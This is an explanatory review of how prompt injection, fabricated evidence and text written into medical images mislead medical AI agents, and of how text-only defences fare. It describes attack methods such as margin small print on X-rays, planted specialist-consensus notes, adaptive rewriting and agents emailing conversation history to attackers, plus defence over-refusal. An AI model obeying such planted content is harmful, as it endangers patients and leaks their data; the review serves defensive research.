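# Adapting text-only defences for medical AI agents to systems that also read medical images: what transfers and what breaks

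## What is a medical agent, and what changes when it reads images?

A medical agent is a system in which a language model works through a clinical task in several steps instead of answering once. Between steps, the model may call other software, search the patient's record or query a second model. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes agents in general as a loop in which software prompts a model, acts on the output (for example, by running a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

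Many of these systems now take images as well as text. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts both and answers in text. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, uses a definition under which a VLM that only describes a scan is not an agent. It becomes one when it also runs detection software, retrieves the patient's record and the relevant guideline, and combines the results. Most of the evidence in the review came from public benchmarks, simulations and old data, and little came from routine clinical work.

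Developers learned to protect medical agents when the input was text, such as notes, laboratory values and retrieved articles. Images are a second kind of input, and it is not obvious which of the existing protections cover them.

### A chest X-ray from another hospital

Suppose a patient with a persistent cough transfers from a small hospital to a larger one, and their chest X-ray from the small hospital comes with them on a disc. The X-ray shows a nodule in the upper right lung. Staff load the file into the larger hospital's image archive, where an agent built on a vision-language model (VLM) opens it together with the referral letter and the notes.

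The agent then calls tools. *MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set for chest X-rays: a classifier that returns disease probabilities, a segmentation program that outlines organs, a program that locates the region matching a phrase, a report generator, and a DICOM processor. DICOM is the standard file format for medical images, and it stores text fields alongside the pixels. These tools return text. In other designs that Chen and colleagues drew on, a tool returns a new image, such as an enlarged crop, which the VLM then reads. So our agent might get a high probability of a nodule from the classifier, enlarge the region, fetch last year's report for comparison and draft a new one. Depending on the agent's permissions, the draft waits for a radiologist or goes straight into the record.

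*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a working radiology viewer with 21 tools. When the task was to find and outline an abnormality on a CT scan, every model operated the tools competently (at least 89% on the execution score), but outcome scores ranged from 0 to 25%. When a simulated detector supplied the finding, outcome scores on the same task rose to between 69 and 100%, which suggests that the main weakness is in reading the images. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points instead to weakness in choosing tools. Its best model, GPT-5.4 (since superseded), reached 31.5% on 107 clinical tasks, and the largest gains came from telling the models which tool to use next. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so they may both be right. Weakness in reading images matters more for security, because it pushes designers towards agents that take their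 findings from a specialised tool, and an agent that reads images poorly is poorly equipped to notice when the tool or the image is wrong.

### How the picture reaches the language model

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. A VLM does something similar with an image, in steps that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) sets out. The system first cuts the picture into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), so that an X-ray scaled to 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 of them. A visual encoder turns the patches into vectors, and in doing so lets each patch take in information from all the others. A connector, often a small neural network, then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The model's input is one sequence:

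H = (v₁, …, vₘ, t₁, …, tₙ)

where the v's are the m visual tokens and the t's the n text tokens, all of the same length. (Some connectors compress, so m can be smaller than the number of patches.) From there on the model handles both kinds together. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes it, text positions can draw directly on what the visual positions hold.

The connector learns its mapping through training, which aims to make images meaningful to the language model. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes the usual two stages: developers first train on large numbers of captioned images, generally with the language model frozen, and then tune the parts together on instruction-following examples.

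### Why words in a picture can act on the model

Suppose someone adds a line of small print to the margin of the X-ray, instructing the system to report clear lungs. A filter that searches the letter, the notes and the user's question won't find the instruction, because it appears only in the image. The model still receives it as visual tokens.

Researchers have traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, the components of a language model that select which positions to take information from. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified heads that select the patches containing written characters and pass the words on. These heads are probably not a separate reading mechanism that one could switch off. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that they overlap with the heads that copy from ordinary text. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*,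 Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) disabled the top tenth of such heads in each of four models, and the models could no longer transcribe. But the same heads also name objects. When pointed at a bird's wing, they made Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". Feucht and colleagues also found that visual tokens already carry linguistic information when they enter the language model, so printed words and depicted objects arrive in much the same form.

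The model also has no separate channel for instructions. This is a general problem with generative models, which NIST says "combine the data and instruction channels".

A command in an image may not work the same way as a command in text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted the same commands in 191 ordinary documents, once as text and once as page images. The documents included no medical images. They tested six small models: Qwen3-VL-8B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Haiku 5.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. (The GPT and Gemini families have newer generations.) In every model, commands to add a marker to the answer or to reformat it succeeded less often from images, though the models had often read them. In one test, Gemini transcribed 91% of the marker commands in images but carried out 38%. When an attack fails, the model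 may therefore have read the command and just not followed it that time.

In Qwen, Liu and colleagues also blocked the rest of the model from attending to the positions where the command stood. This stopped the command completely in text but barely helped in images, where the marker command's success rate fell from 53% to 47%. The encoder had already spread the command over the page's other visual tokens, so they had to block the entire page. Masking the suspicious region of an image such as the X-ray after encoding therefore comes too late, but erasing the words from the pixels before encoding may still work.

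Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts written text from an image. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen an OCR transcript instead of the page image, it carried out the marker and formatting commands 42% of the time, compared with 1% for the image. Ashraf and colleagues give their clinical agents OCR as a tool. An agent with this tool can therefore obey a command that it would have ignored in the image.

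Medical images contain a good deal of writing, so the presence of words is not in itself grounds for alarm. Scanners and technicians burn labels into the pixels, sometimes with patient details, and *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (2025) is about finding those details so that hospitals can remove them. X-rays usually have an "R" or "L" to mark the side of the body. *Dyslexify* (2025) found stronger signs of sensitivity to text in an encoder trained on X-rays than in one trained on skin lesions, and suggests these markers as a possible reason.

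### Who can alter which input

Several people handled the disc in our case before anyone at the receiving hospital saw it. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) mapped such routes in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. An outside imaging provider, or anyone with access to its systems, can change the pixels and the file's text fields at the source. Discs typically travel unprotected, and the protection on server transfers varies in quality.

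A person who can write to the image archive can change both the current X-ray and the earlier one the agent compares it with. HIPAA Journal reported that researchers at TrendAI found 3,627 DICOM imaging servers in more than 100 countries reachable directly from the public internet, many of them archives or workstations that connect to the scanners. This count doesn't show how often anyone has altered an image.

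If the hospital uses a cloud model, the image and the prompt leave the building again. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension could change what a clinician sends. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studies an attacker who intercepts the connection to the model and inserts instructions or false facts. Running the model on site, as Chen and colleagues propose, closes this route but leaves the disc and the archive as exposed as before.

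The remaining route is material the agent may retrieve, such as a guideline, a similar past case or a web page. Whoever controls that source controls some of what the model reads, without needing access to the patient's file. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. In an agent, the damage can go beyond incorrect text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that an injected instruction can affect which tool the model selects, the values it passes to that tool and how it interprets the results.

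### Instructions and false evidence

Prompt injection is content that an attacker places in the data a model reads to change the model's output or actions. A text-in-image injection is a prompt injection written into the pixels of an image (papers also call this "visual" or "typographic" prompt injection). A pixel perturbation is a small calculated change to the image that contains no readable text but still alters the output. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that developers trained the model to refuse. The literature does not reliably distinguish these attacks. For instance, *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) uses "typographic prompt injection" for harmful requests that the user submits as pictures, which are jailbreaks under the definitions used here.

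These names describe how an attack enters the system, but what it does there matters more for judging defences. Some attacks give the system an instruction, while others supply only false evidence, changing what the system takes to be the patient's findings. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) draws a similar distinction for text. Prompt injection, in its narrower sense, gives the model an instruction to follow, whereas fabricated evidence leaves the user's task intact and corrupts the material the model uses to answer.

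Most carriers can do either job, as the X-ray case shows:

| What the attacker changes | Used as an instruction | Used as false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the letter or a retrieved document | A sentence directs the agent to report clear lungs | The letter mentions a benign biopsy that never took place |
| Words inside the picture | Small print in the margin gives the same direction | A false label swaps left and right, or gives an earlier date |
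| Pixels, without readable words | A calculated pattern steers the model to a chosen output | A calculated pattern makes the nodule register as normal lung |
| The picture as a whole | (no instruction) | Someone paints the nodule out, or substitutes another patient's film |

The last row no longer requires specialist skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two generally accessible image models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to produce chest X-rays of specific diseases for a test on radiologists in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes two failures in radiology. A model can misread a real image, or the image itself can be fabricated, in which case interpreting it accurately does not help.

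A warning in the prompt to ignore any instructions found in documents might work against the small print in the margin. It can't help with the painted-out nodule, because that attack contains no instructions. An agent that follows the warning perfectly will still report clear lungs, which is an accurate description of the altered film. A second look at the same image might find the nodule if the attack used only small print, because the nodule is still there.

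Some attacks are hard to classify as either planted orders or altered findings. For example, a planted line might state that a specialist has judged the nodule harmless. This gives no order, but it doesn't alter a finding either, if a finding is something observed or measured in the patient. It adds a judgement based on findings, and the attack relies on the agent deferring to that judgement.

### What counts as a defence that transfers

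Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Studies define this goal differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues count responses that carry out the planted command. *Reading Between the Pixels* counts requests with which the model complies, as judged by GPT-4o. Clusmann and colleagues measure the rise in missed lesions. GPT-4o, now long superseded, missed 22% of lesions without an attack and 89% with one, which gives a rate of 67%. Subtracting the baseline is sensible because it excludes the misses that would have happened without an attack.

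Clean accuracy is accuracy on cases that nobody has attacked, and it depends heavily on the cases chosen. Liu and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with reference answers. On the original questions, Qwen's score when reading page images was 99% of its score when reading text. On questions that required combining two pieces of evidence, it was 62%. Comparing this year's X-ray with last year's also requires combining two pieces of evidence, so a test on single, simple images could miss most of the accuracy lost to a defence.

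A defence transfers if it still lowers attack success on image input without an unacceptable loss of clean accuracy. Write A₀ and A₁ for attack success on images without and with the defence, and C₀ and C₁ for clean accuracy. The test is then

A₁ < A₀ and C₀ − C₁ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest loss the clinical use can bear. No general value for δ exists; a hospital may put up with clumsier reports and hardly with more missed nodules. NIST likewise recommends judging robustness and accuracy together.

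A₀ must be measured on images. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5-nano followed commands to add a marker 78% of the time in text and never in images, under the same system prompt. A researcher who added a defence and then compared 78% in text with 0% in images would credit the defence with a reduction it did not cause.

A₁ also depends on how strong the attack is. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence or the system's answers. NIST wants people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because new defences often look strong until someone does. Liu and colleagues used a milder test than a true adaptive attack. They allowed up to eight prepared wordings per document, ordered by how well each had worked on other documents, and counted a success if any one of them worked. Even this shrank the advantage of images over text on the marker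 command from 37 percentage points to 3 for Qwen, though the advantage remained significant throughout for GPT-5-nano.

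## How are text-only medical agents defended, and how well does it work?

Commercial language models come with safety training, but it has done little to stop planted text from producing dangerous medical advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, all long superseded). In half of them, software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. When the attack aimed for a milder recommendation, such as red ginseng for diabetes, the text drew on the patient's situation. For the most dangerous recommendations, it cited invented meta-analyses and guidelines. The model's next reply contained an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations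 (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without hidden text. Two turns later, the reply to a follow-up question still contained one in 75 of the attacked conversations.

The study appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. Two months earlier, the same team had tried one of the worst scenarios, thalidomide for a pregnant patient, on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were flagship models then but now have successors. The attack got past their built-in protection in 14 of 15 runs. Fifteen runs are too few to give a precise rate, and the attacker rewrote the patient's own message, which is a stronger position than planting a sentence in a document.

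An agent with tools can do more damage than a chatbot. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents a web browser and an email account and planted text on simulated web pages. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 emailed the user's conversation history to the attacker every time. An agent running on Llama 3.2 did so 10% of the time, which Qiu and colleagues attributed to its weakness at following instructions and using tools. If they are right, a low attack rate in a weak model is not evidence that the model is safe. All of these models are now old.

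Planted text can mislead a model without containing a command. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Across 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-pro and Claude-sonnet-4.6 (since superseded), mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, defined here as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%.

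The way a false claim was presented strongly affected its success. Claims presented as the patient's own belief succeeded 18.5% of the time, flat statements of fact 65.2%, and claims attributed to a guideline or a hospital document 69.5%. Accuracy on medical questions did not reliably predict resistance. Gemini-3.1-pro, with high reasoning effort, had the best accuracy without an attack (83.5%) but lost 65.0% of its correct answers under attack, while GPT-5.4, with medium effort, scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. A single false claim is more dangerous when no other claim opposes it. Average attack success dropped to 18.7% when Zhou and colleagues supplied a true sentence for the right answer alongside false ones for all the others.

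Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the attacked answers and judged 38.2% to be at once wrong, influenced by the false sentence and potentially seriously harmful. That rate is probably too high for attacked answers overall, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% across the benchmark.

### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defences to add change the prompt. A developer can warn the model that the data it is about to read may contain instructions meant to change its task, put markers around the data, or repeat the task after the data so that the model reads the real request last. None of these can force the model to ignore an attack, because the defence and the attack are both part of the same input.

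A second approach puts a detector in front of the system. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, trained on examples of injected and ordinary text, that scores each input. DataSentinel gives a language model the suspicious data along with a task that has a known answer, such as repeating a secret word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, something in the data must have diverted it. When either detector flags a record, the system gives no answer.

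Other tools delete the suspicious text and let the system answer from the rest. PromptArmor does this by asking a general-purpose language model to find any injected passage.

Developers can also change the model itself. They train it on examples in which the data contains a stray instruction and reward it for sticking to the original task. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained in this way. (Agents that store past cases need separate protection for that memory.)

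All of these defences assume that injected instructions are the main threat, and in medicine that assumption matters more than the differences between the defences.

### Warnings and filters help a little

Zhou and colleagues tested a warning on 600 of their questions. It told the model that the added context might be false, outdated or misleading, and to ignore anything that conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. Attack success fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini-3.1-pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude-sonnet-4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. The models still adopted the false claim in a large share of cases, even though the warning described the threat exactly. Clean accuracy barely changed for Claude and Qwen but fell by almost four points for Gemini.

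Letting the model search the web worked better in one test. On a small set of very hard questions, the success rate of attacks on Gemini-3.1-pro fell from 81.5% to 16.1% with search. The rate for the smaller Gemini-3.1-flash-lite fell less, from 78.3% to 40.7%. Search seems to help most when the model can weigh what it finds against the planted claim, though the question set is too small for firm conclusions.

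The results are messier on *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of 9,697 cases. Most are harmless or borderline questions, which measure how much a defence reduces the model's usefulness. The attack is in the user's question in 644 cases and in a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update, in 582. A judge model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Lee, Jang and Choi report the share of answers rated 2 or more and the share rated 3 or more, which they treat as severe.

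Researchers tested 13 older open models with a hardened prompt, a filter on the question, a filter on retrieved documents, and the two filters combined. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the hardened prompt cut the rate of severe harm caused by poisoned documents from 7.8% to 1.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same prompt raised the share of answers rated 2 or more from 57.8% to 75.0%. The combined filters cut severe harm in Meditron-70B, a medical model, from 53.1% to 37.5%, but over-refusal, the share of harmless questions it refused, rose from 16.0% to 33.6%.

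The totals work out to 131 attacked cases per model and defence, so a shift of a few points can come from two or three cases. The judge also returned unusable output 27% of the time, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted every such case as harmful, which inflates the absolute rates. The finding that no single defence was best for every model still holds.

### Why persuasion gets through

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) is the most direct comparison of all four kinds of defence on medical agents. It tests two systems in which several language-model agents work on a case together. MDAgents rates the complexity of a case, then assigns it to one clinician agent, a team of specialists or several teams. In MedAgents, specialist agents analyse the case, combine their analyses into a report and revise it until they agree. On the paper's main benchmark, MDAgents ran on Qwen3.8-27B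 and on Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, while MedAgents ran only on Qwen.

That benchmark was 591 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers a list of answers. The attacker adds one passage to the end of the description in favour of a random wrong answer. Sakib and colleagues adapted eight such attacks from earlier work. Two give the model orders, for example by assigning it a persona that ignores evidence. The other six use only persuasion, such as an invented study, a reported consensus of specialists or an imitation of an alert from hospital software.

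They measured targeted attack success, which is the share of cases where the system answers correctly without an attack but switches to the attacker's chosen answer when attacked. This is stricter than the measure in MedMisBench, which also counts switches to any other wrong answer. The table shows the average percentage over all eight attacks. The last row is their own method.

| Defence | What it does | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | MDAgents, Llama |
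|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 |
| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its task | 18.7 | 11.4 | 61.1 |
| Repeated task | Restates the task after the data | 25.7 | 19.5 | 55.5 |
| Delimiters | Marks where the data begins and ends | 27.8 | 18.4 | 62.0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | Flags injected text with a classifier | 18.7 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| DataSentinel | Flags data that derails a task with a known answer | 18.3 | 13.4 | 37.0 |
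| PromptArmor | Finds and deletes injected text | 15.0 | 9.9 | 23.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Swaps in a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions | – | – | 54.7 |
| Sakib and colleagues | Checks judgements against the patient's findings | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

PromptGuard 2 and PromptArmor work much better against attacks that give orders than against attacks that persuade, a difference the averages don't show. PromptGuard 2 stopped both attacks that give orders in every system but had no effect on the six that persuade. With MDAgents on Llama, PromptArmor cut the success rate of the stronger order-giving attack from 99.8% to 2.3%, but that of the note reporting a specialist consensus only from 53.4% to 43.5%. PromptArmor flagged none of the persuasive texts planted in MedMisBench and MPIB.

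A detector needs some feature that separates an attack from legitimate text. When the attack is an order, that feature is the order itself. A fake note saying that specialists recommend a certain treatment has no such feature, because hospital records are full of real notes like it. Spotting the fake requires knowing whether the recommendation suits this patient. Training a model to ignore stray instructions also fails, because the note contains no instruction.

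PromptArmor did almost eliminate one persuasion attack, in which a self-described specialist states an opinion in the first person (from 35.8% to 1.2% with MDAgents on Llama). Such a sentence probably looks out of place in a patient description, which would make it easier to spot than a well-imitated consultation note.

The table rows for PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel also overstate how well these defences work, because a flagged record gets no answer. The attack fails, but the clinician gets no help either. In a smaller test on 100 cases with MedGemma-27B, a medical model, the two detectors left 25–28% of attacked records unanswered. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working on a patient could deliberately plant a crude instruction to trigger the detectors. Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success by about six points, but it lowered the clean accuracy of MDAgents from 81.4%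 to 61.9%, a loss too large for any clinical use.

### Agents that read the same text do not protect one another

Sakib and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a team of agents that read and criticise one another's reasoning instead of a single model. On Qwen, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against the MDAgents team and 21.7% against the MedAgents team. On Llama, attacks succeeded more often against a team (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

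A team of agents helps when its members make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. Here every agent reads the same record, and the planted passage in it pushes them all towards the same wrong answer. When MDAgents on Llama used a team, a majority of its members settled on the same wrong answer for roughly 20% of unattacked records. The planted passage raised this to almost two thirds, and the shared wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. This is an extreme case of joint error, in which components of one system are wrong on the same case.

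An attack can instead start inside a single agent. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious one that forged citations and claimed false agreement. The average safety score fell by only 2.7% when the agents communicated in a decentralised network and by 9.6% when they all wrote to a shared pool. Adding an agent that looked for the malicious one and cut it off restored most of the loss. This defence doesn't help when the false text is in the patient's record, because none of the agents is misbehaving. Intervening partway through the discussion can also do harm. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) found that people who did so at weak points could change the diagnosis.

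Outside medicine, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, varied how many of three agents read a false passage. They compared debate with a majority vote without discussion on general-knowledge, common-sense and moral questions. With one misinformed agent, debate was no better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was worse. Debate had looked robust in this setting only because the agents that hadn't read the passage outnumbered the one that had. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 percentage points. So discussion can correct some answers even when every agent has read the same falsehood. This is in slight tension with the medical results, but Becker and colleagues compared debate with a vote among equally misinformed agents, whereas Sakib and colleagues compared teams with a single model.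 Neither result would justify relying on discussion as a medical team's only defence.

### Checking judgements against findings

Sakib and colleagues built their own method on a follow-up test of the cases where the attack had worked. They showed the same model the planted passage again and asked only whether the patient's findings supported it. Qwen and Llama each rejected the passage in 84–89% of these cases. The models could usually tell that the claim was unsupported, but they followed it when it was part of the record they were answering from.

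The method therefore makes this check a separate step. It borrows from clinical notes, which keep findings (what the patient reports and what the examination and tests show) separate from judgements (the assessment and the plan). The judgements should follow from the findings.

One of their cases concerns a newborn exposed to HIV. Without an attack, MDAgents recommends zidovudine, an antiviral drug that lowers the baby's risk of infection. When the attacker adds a note saying that, by expert consensus, reassurance is enough, MDAgents instead recommends reassurance and follow-up. The defence starts from that answer and proceeds as follows.

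1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads the record one sentence at a time and labels each as a finding or a judgement. Sentences that mix the two, or that are unclear, count as judgements. In the newborn's record, it labels as judgements both the planted note and a true statement that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, screens the judgements. It asks whether any of them supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands and the process ends, since a passage that doesn't favour the answer is unlikely to have caused it. Here the planted note supports reassurance, so the process continues.
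3. The same larger model checks each judgement against the findings and general medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions are to disregard who supposedly made the claim, so "expert consensus" carries no weight. The statement about high risk passes and the planted note fails.
4. The defence deletes the judgements that failed and leaves the rest of the record as it was. MDAgents decides again and recommends zidovudine.

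In symbols, let S be the medical system, q the question and r the record, which the first step splits into findings F and judgements J. The system's first answer is S(r, q). If the screening step finds nothing in J that could have influenced this answer, it is final. Otherwise the final answer is

S(F ∪ J₊, q)

where J₊ contains the judgements that passed the check. The defence needs no access to the inside of S and no training, and it costs about $2 per 1,000 records, not counting the second answers.

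Much of the protection comes from the separation in the first step. When Sakib and colleagues left it out, the checker compared the planted note with the whole record, which included the note itself, and the specialist-consensus attack succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%. Without the screening step, the system was no better protected and had to answer again for 56% of records instead of about 30%. These tests used 100 MedQA cases.

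The checking step is more of a compromise, because it lets some attacks through so that the system can keep some of the useful judgements in a suspicious record. Without it, the defence deletes every judgement in the record, including true ones. The average success rate of two attacks was then 5–7%, compared with 10–12% for the full method. But on 50 very hard questions to which the researchers had added a correct note, accuracy was 40% without the checking step and 52% with it.

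The full method cut attack success on MedQA to 4–7% across the systems tested and changed clean accuracy by no more than half a point. It also worked on MedGemma-27B, where the success rate of attacks on MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0%. On the MedMisBench questions, the success rate against MDAgents running on Qwen fell from 25.5–36.1%, depending on the subset, to 3.8–5.4%.

MPIB, which uses free-text answers, was a harder test, and the defended systems still gave harmful advice in roughly one case in six. The defence reduced the share of answers that the judge model rated as harmful from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents on Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% on Llama. Severe harm on Llama fell proportionally more, from 10.0% to 2.1%.

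### The cost to true notes

The defence changed only 0.2% of correct answers on records without planted text, but this figure doesn't capture an important drawback. A real record often contains the opinion of a specialist who knows more than the model. Such an opinion looks just like the planted notes, so the defence may lead the model to discount it too.

To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added notes in the same style that supported the correct answer. With MDAgents on Qwen, these notes raised accuracy on MedQA from 89% to 98%, and the defence lowered it to 93%. On MedMisXpertQA, the hardest part of MedMisBench, the notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence lowered it to 52%, removing about two thirds of the benefit of the expert advice.

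The checker keeps a judgement only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to delete true judgements on questions that the model can't answer, where advice is most valuable. Of the true notes whose deletion was followed by a wrong answer, 92% belonged to questions that the system also got wrong without the note. Sakib and colleagues suggest that access to trusted medical sources might reduce this loss, but they did not test it.

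It is also unclear how often the defence would intervene on real records. It intervened on only about 1% of the unattacked test records, but these came from exam questions and benchmarks. Exam questions mostly give findings and leave the judgement to the reader. Hospital notes are longer and contain many assessments, including disputed and outdated ones, so the rate could be much higher.

### Attackers who adapt

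An attacker who knows how the defence works can target one of its steps. Sakib and colleagues wrote three such attacks. In the first, the attacker presents a recommendation as a finding to fool the labelling. In the second, the attacker argues against the other answers without naming the one they favour, to get past the screening. In the third, the attacker claims that someone has already checked their claim against the findings. On 100 MedQA cases, these attacks succeeded 19–52% of the time without the defence and 3–14% with it. The second was the most successful.

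Attacks got past the defence more often when a language model rewrote the planted text after each failed attempt, up to five times, seeing only the system's final answer. An attack counted as a success if any version worked. These attacks succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. The defence still cut success by roughly half or more, but fixed attacks had succeeded against it in only 4–7% of cases.

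These tests also leave out the worst case. They covered an attacker who rewrote the text and another who knew about the defence, but nobody has yet tested one who does both, as a determined attacker naturally would. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that access to the defence's own models might help an attacker further. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the attacker can see the system's answers. Someone who plants a note in a patient's file may never learn what the agent recommended, whereas someone who can run a copy of the system can try as often as they like.

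### False findings

The method takes the findings in the record as given. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that it does not defend against planted text that changes a finding, such as a laboratory value. Such text could also make the check itself unreliable, because the check depends on the findings being true.

Suppose the attacker in the newborn's case adds no note about expert consensus but changes the viral load from detectable to undetectable. The first step would label the false value as a finding, making it part of the evidence. The statement that the baby is at high risk would conflict with that evidence. If the system still recommended zidovudine because of that statement, the checker might well delete it, and the defence would then remove the correct warning.

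With the defence in place, the attack that presented its recommendation as a finding succeeded in only 3–5% of cases. This does not show whether the defence would stop a false finding, such as a false viral load, because the labelling model could still recognise the attack as a recommendation and a false viral load contains no recommendation.

The labelling instructions also define findings broadly, including past procedures and the results of tests and imaging as the record reports them. In the case of the transferred X-ray, the method would check a planted line saying that a specialist considers the nodule harmless, because that counts as a judgement. It would not check a line reporting a benign biopsy that never took place, or a false report that last year's X-ray was clear, because both count as findings. Sakib and colleagues leave such changes to checks at the source of the data, which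 for the X-ray would mean the scanner, the disc and the image archive.

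## How easily do altered images mislead medical models?

In the main medical studies, adding words to an image lowered the accuracy of every vision-language model tested, in some cases to zero. Much of the added text was a false label, report or status readout rather than a command, so it resembles a planted note from a specialist more than an order to ignore the user. Small calculated changes to the pixels, without words, can also mislead a model, but they take more effort and succeed less often.

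### Commands written into scans

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether commands could make models call cancerous organs healthy. They took one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images of the gut, and microscope slides. The models were asked to describe each image using a template. The researchers added a command to describe the organ but call it healthy, placing it in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before. They made 594 attacks on four models, all now long superseded.

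| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Commands in the preceding image did the least harm. Attacks worked on every type of image, from ultrasound (a 32-point rise in missed lesions) to microscope slides (61 points), though three patients per type are too few to rank the types.

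The researchers also tried making the text hard to see by printing it in a colour close to the background or shrinking it. This made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective than bold text against the Claude models, with the share of missed lesions dropping from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models may have failed to read the faint text, in which case models that read images better would lose this protection. The 14% is also lower than the 35% that Claude 3 Opus missed with no attack, which illustrates how noisy results from 18 patients can be.

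Clusmann and colleagues then tested two defences, separately and together, on 54 attack scenarios per model. The first was a prompt telling the model to answer ethically. The second was a supervisor, a second copy of the same model, which received the first answer, checked the image for malicious content, and then either repeated the answer or wrote its own. Neither defence, alone or combined with the other, helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethics prompt reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

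That is a large improvement, but every image in the study contained a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. A prompt that only made the model more likely to report lesions would also have looked like a defence.

The supervisor's failure is less surprising because it was exposed to the same attack as the model it supervised, just as the text-only agents all read one poisoned record. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of dermatology agents, also points out that such a supervisor only looks at the same image again.

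### Pen marks on pathology slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides. They note how many lymph nodes contain cancer, for instance, or circle a suspicious area, and when the laboratory scans the slide the ink becomes part of the image. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, asked whether such notes could mislead a model with no attacker involved. (This was a preprint of December 2024. The EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden that co-led the work, reports that the final version appeared in NEJM AI in 2025.)

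Five German pathology institutes each screened at least 100 random cases for pen marks. On average, 18.1% of the slides had them, and two thirds of the marked slides contained readable text.

Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then answered three kinds of question about 42 slides: the stage of a bowel tumour, the number of lymph nodes with cancer, and the mutation behind a thyroid cancer. On unlabelled slides, the models averaged 52%, 31% and 64% on the three tasks. With false handwritten labels, all three models scored 0%. With correct labels, the two Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

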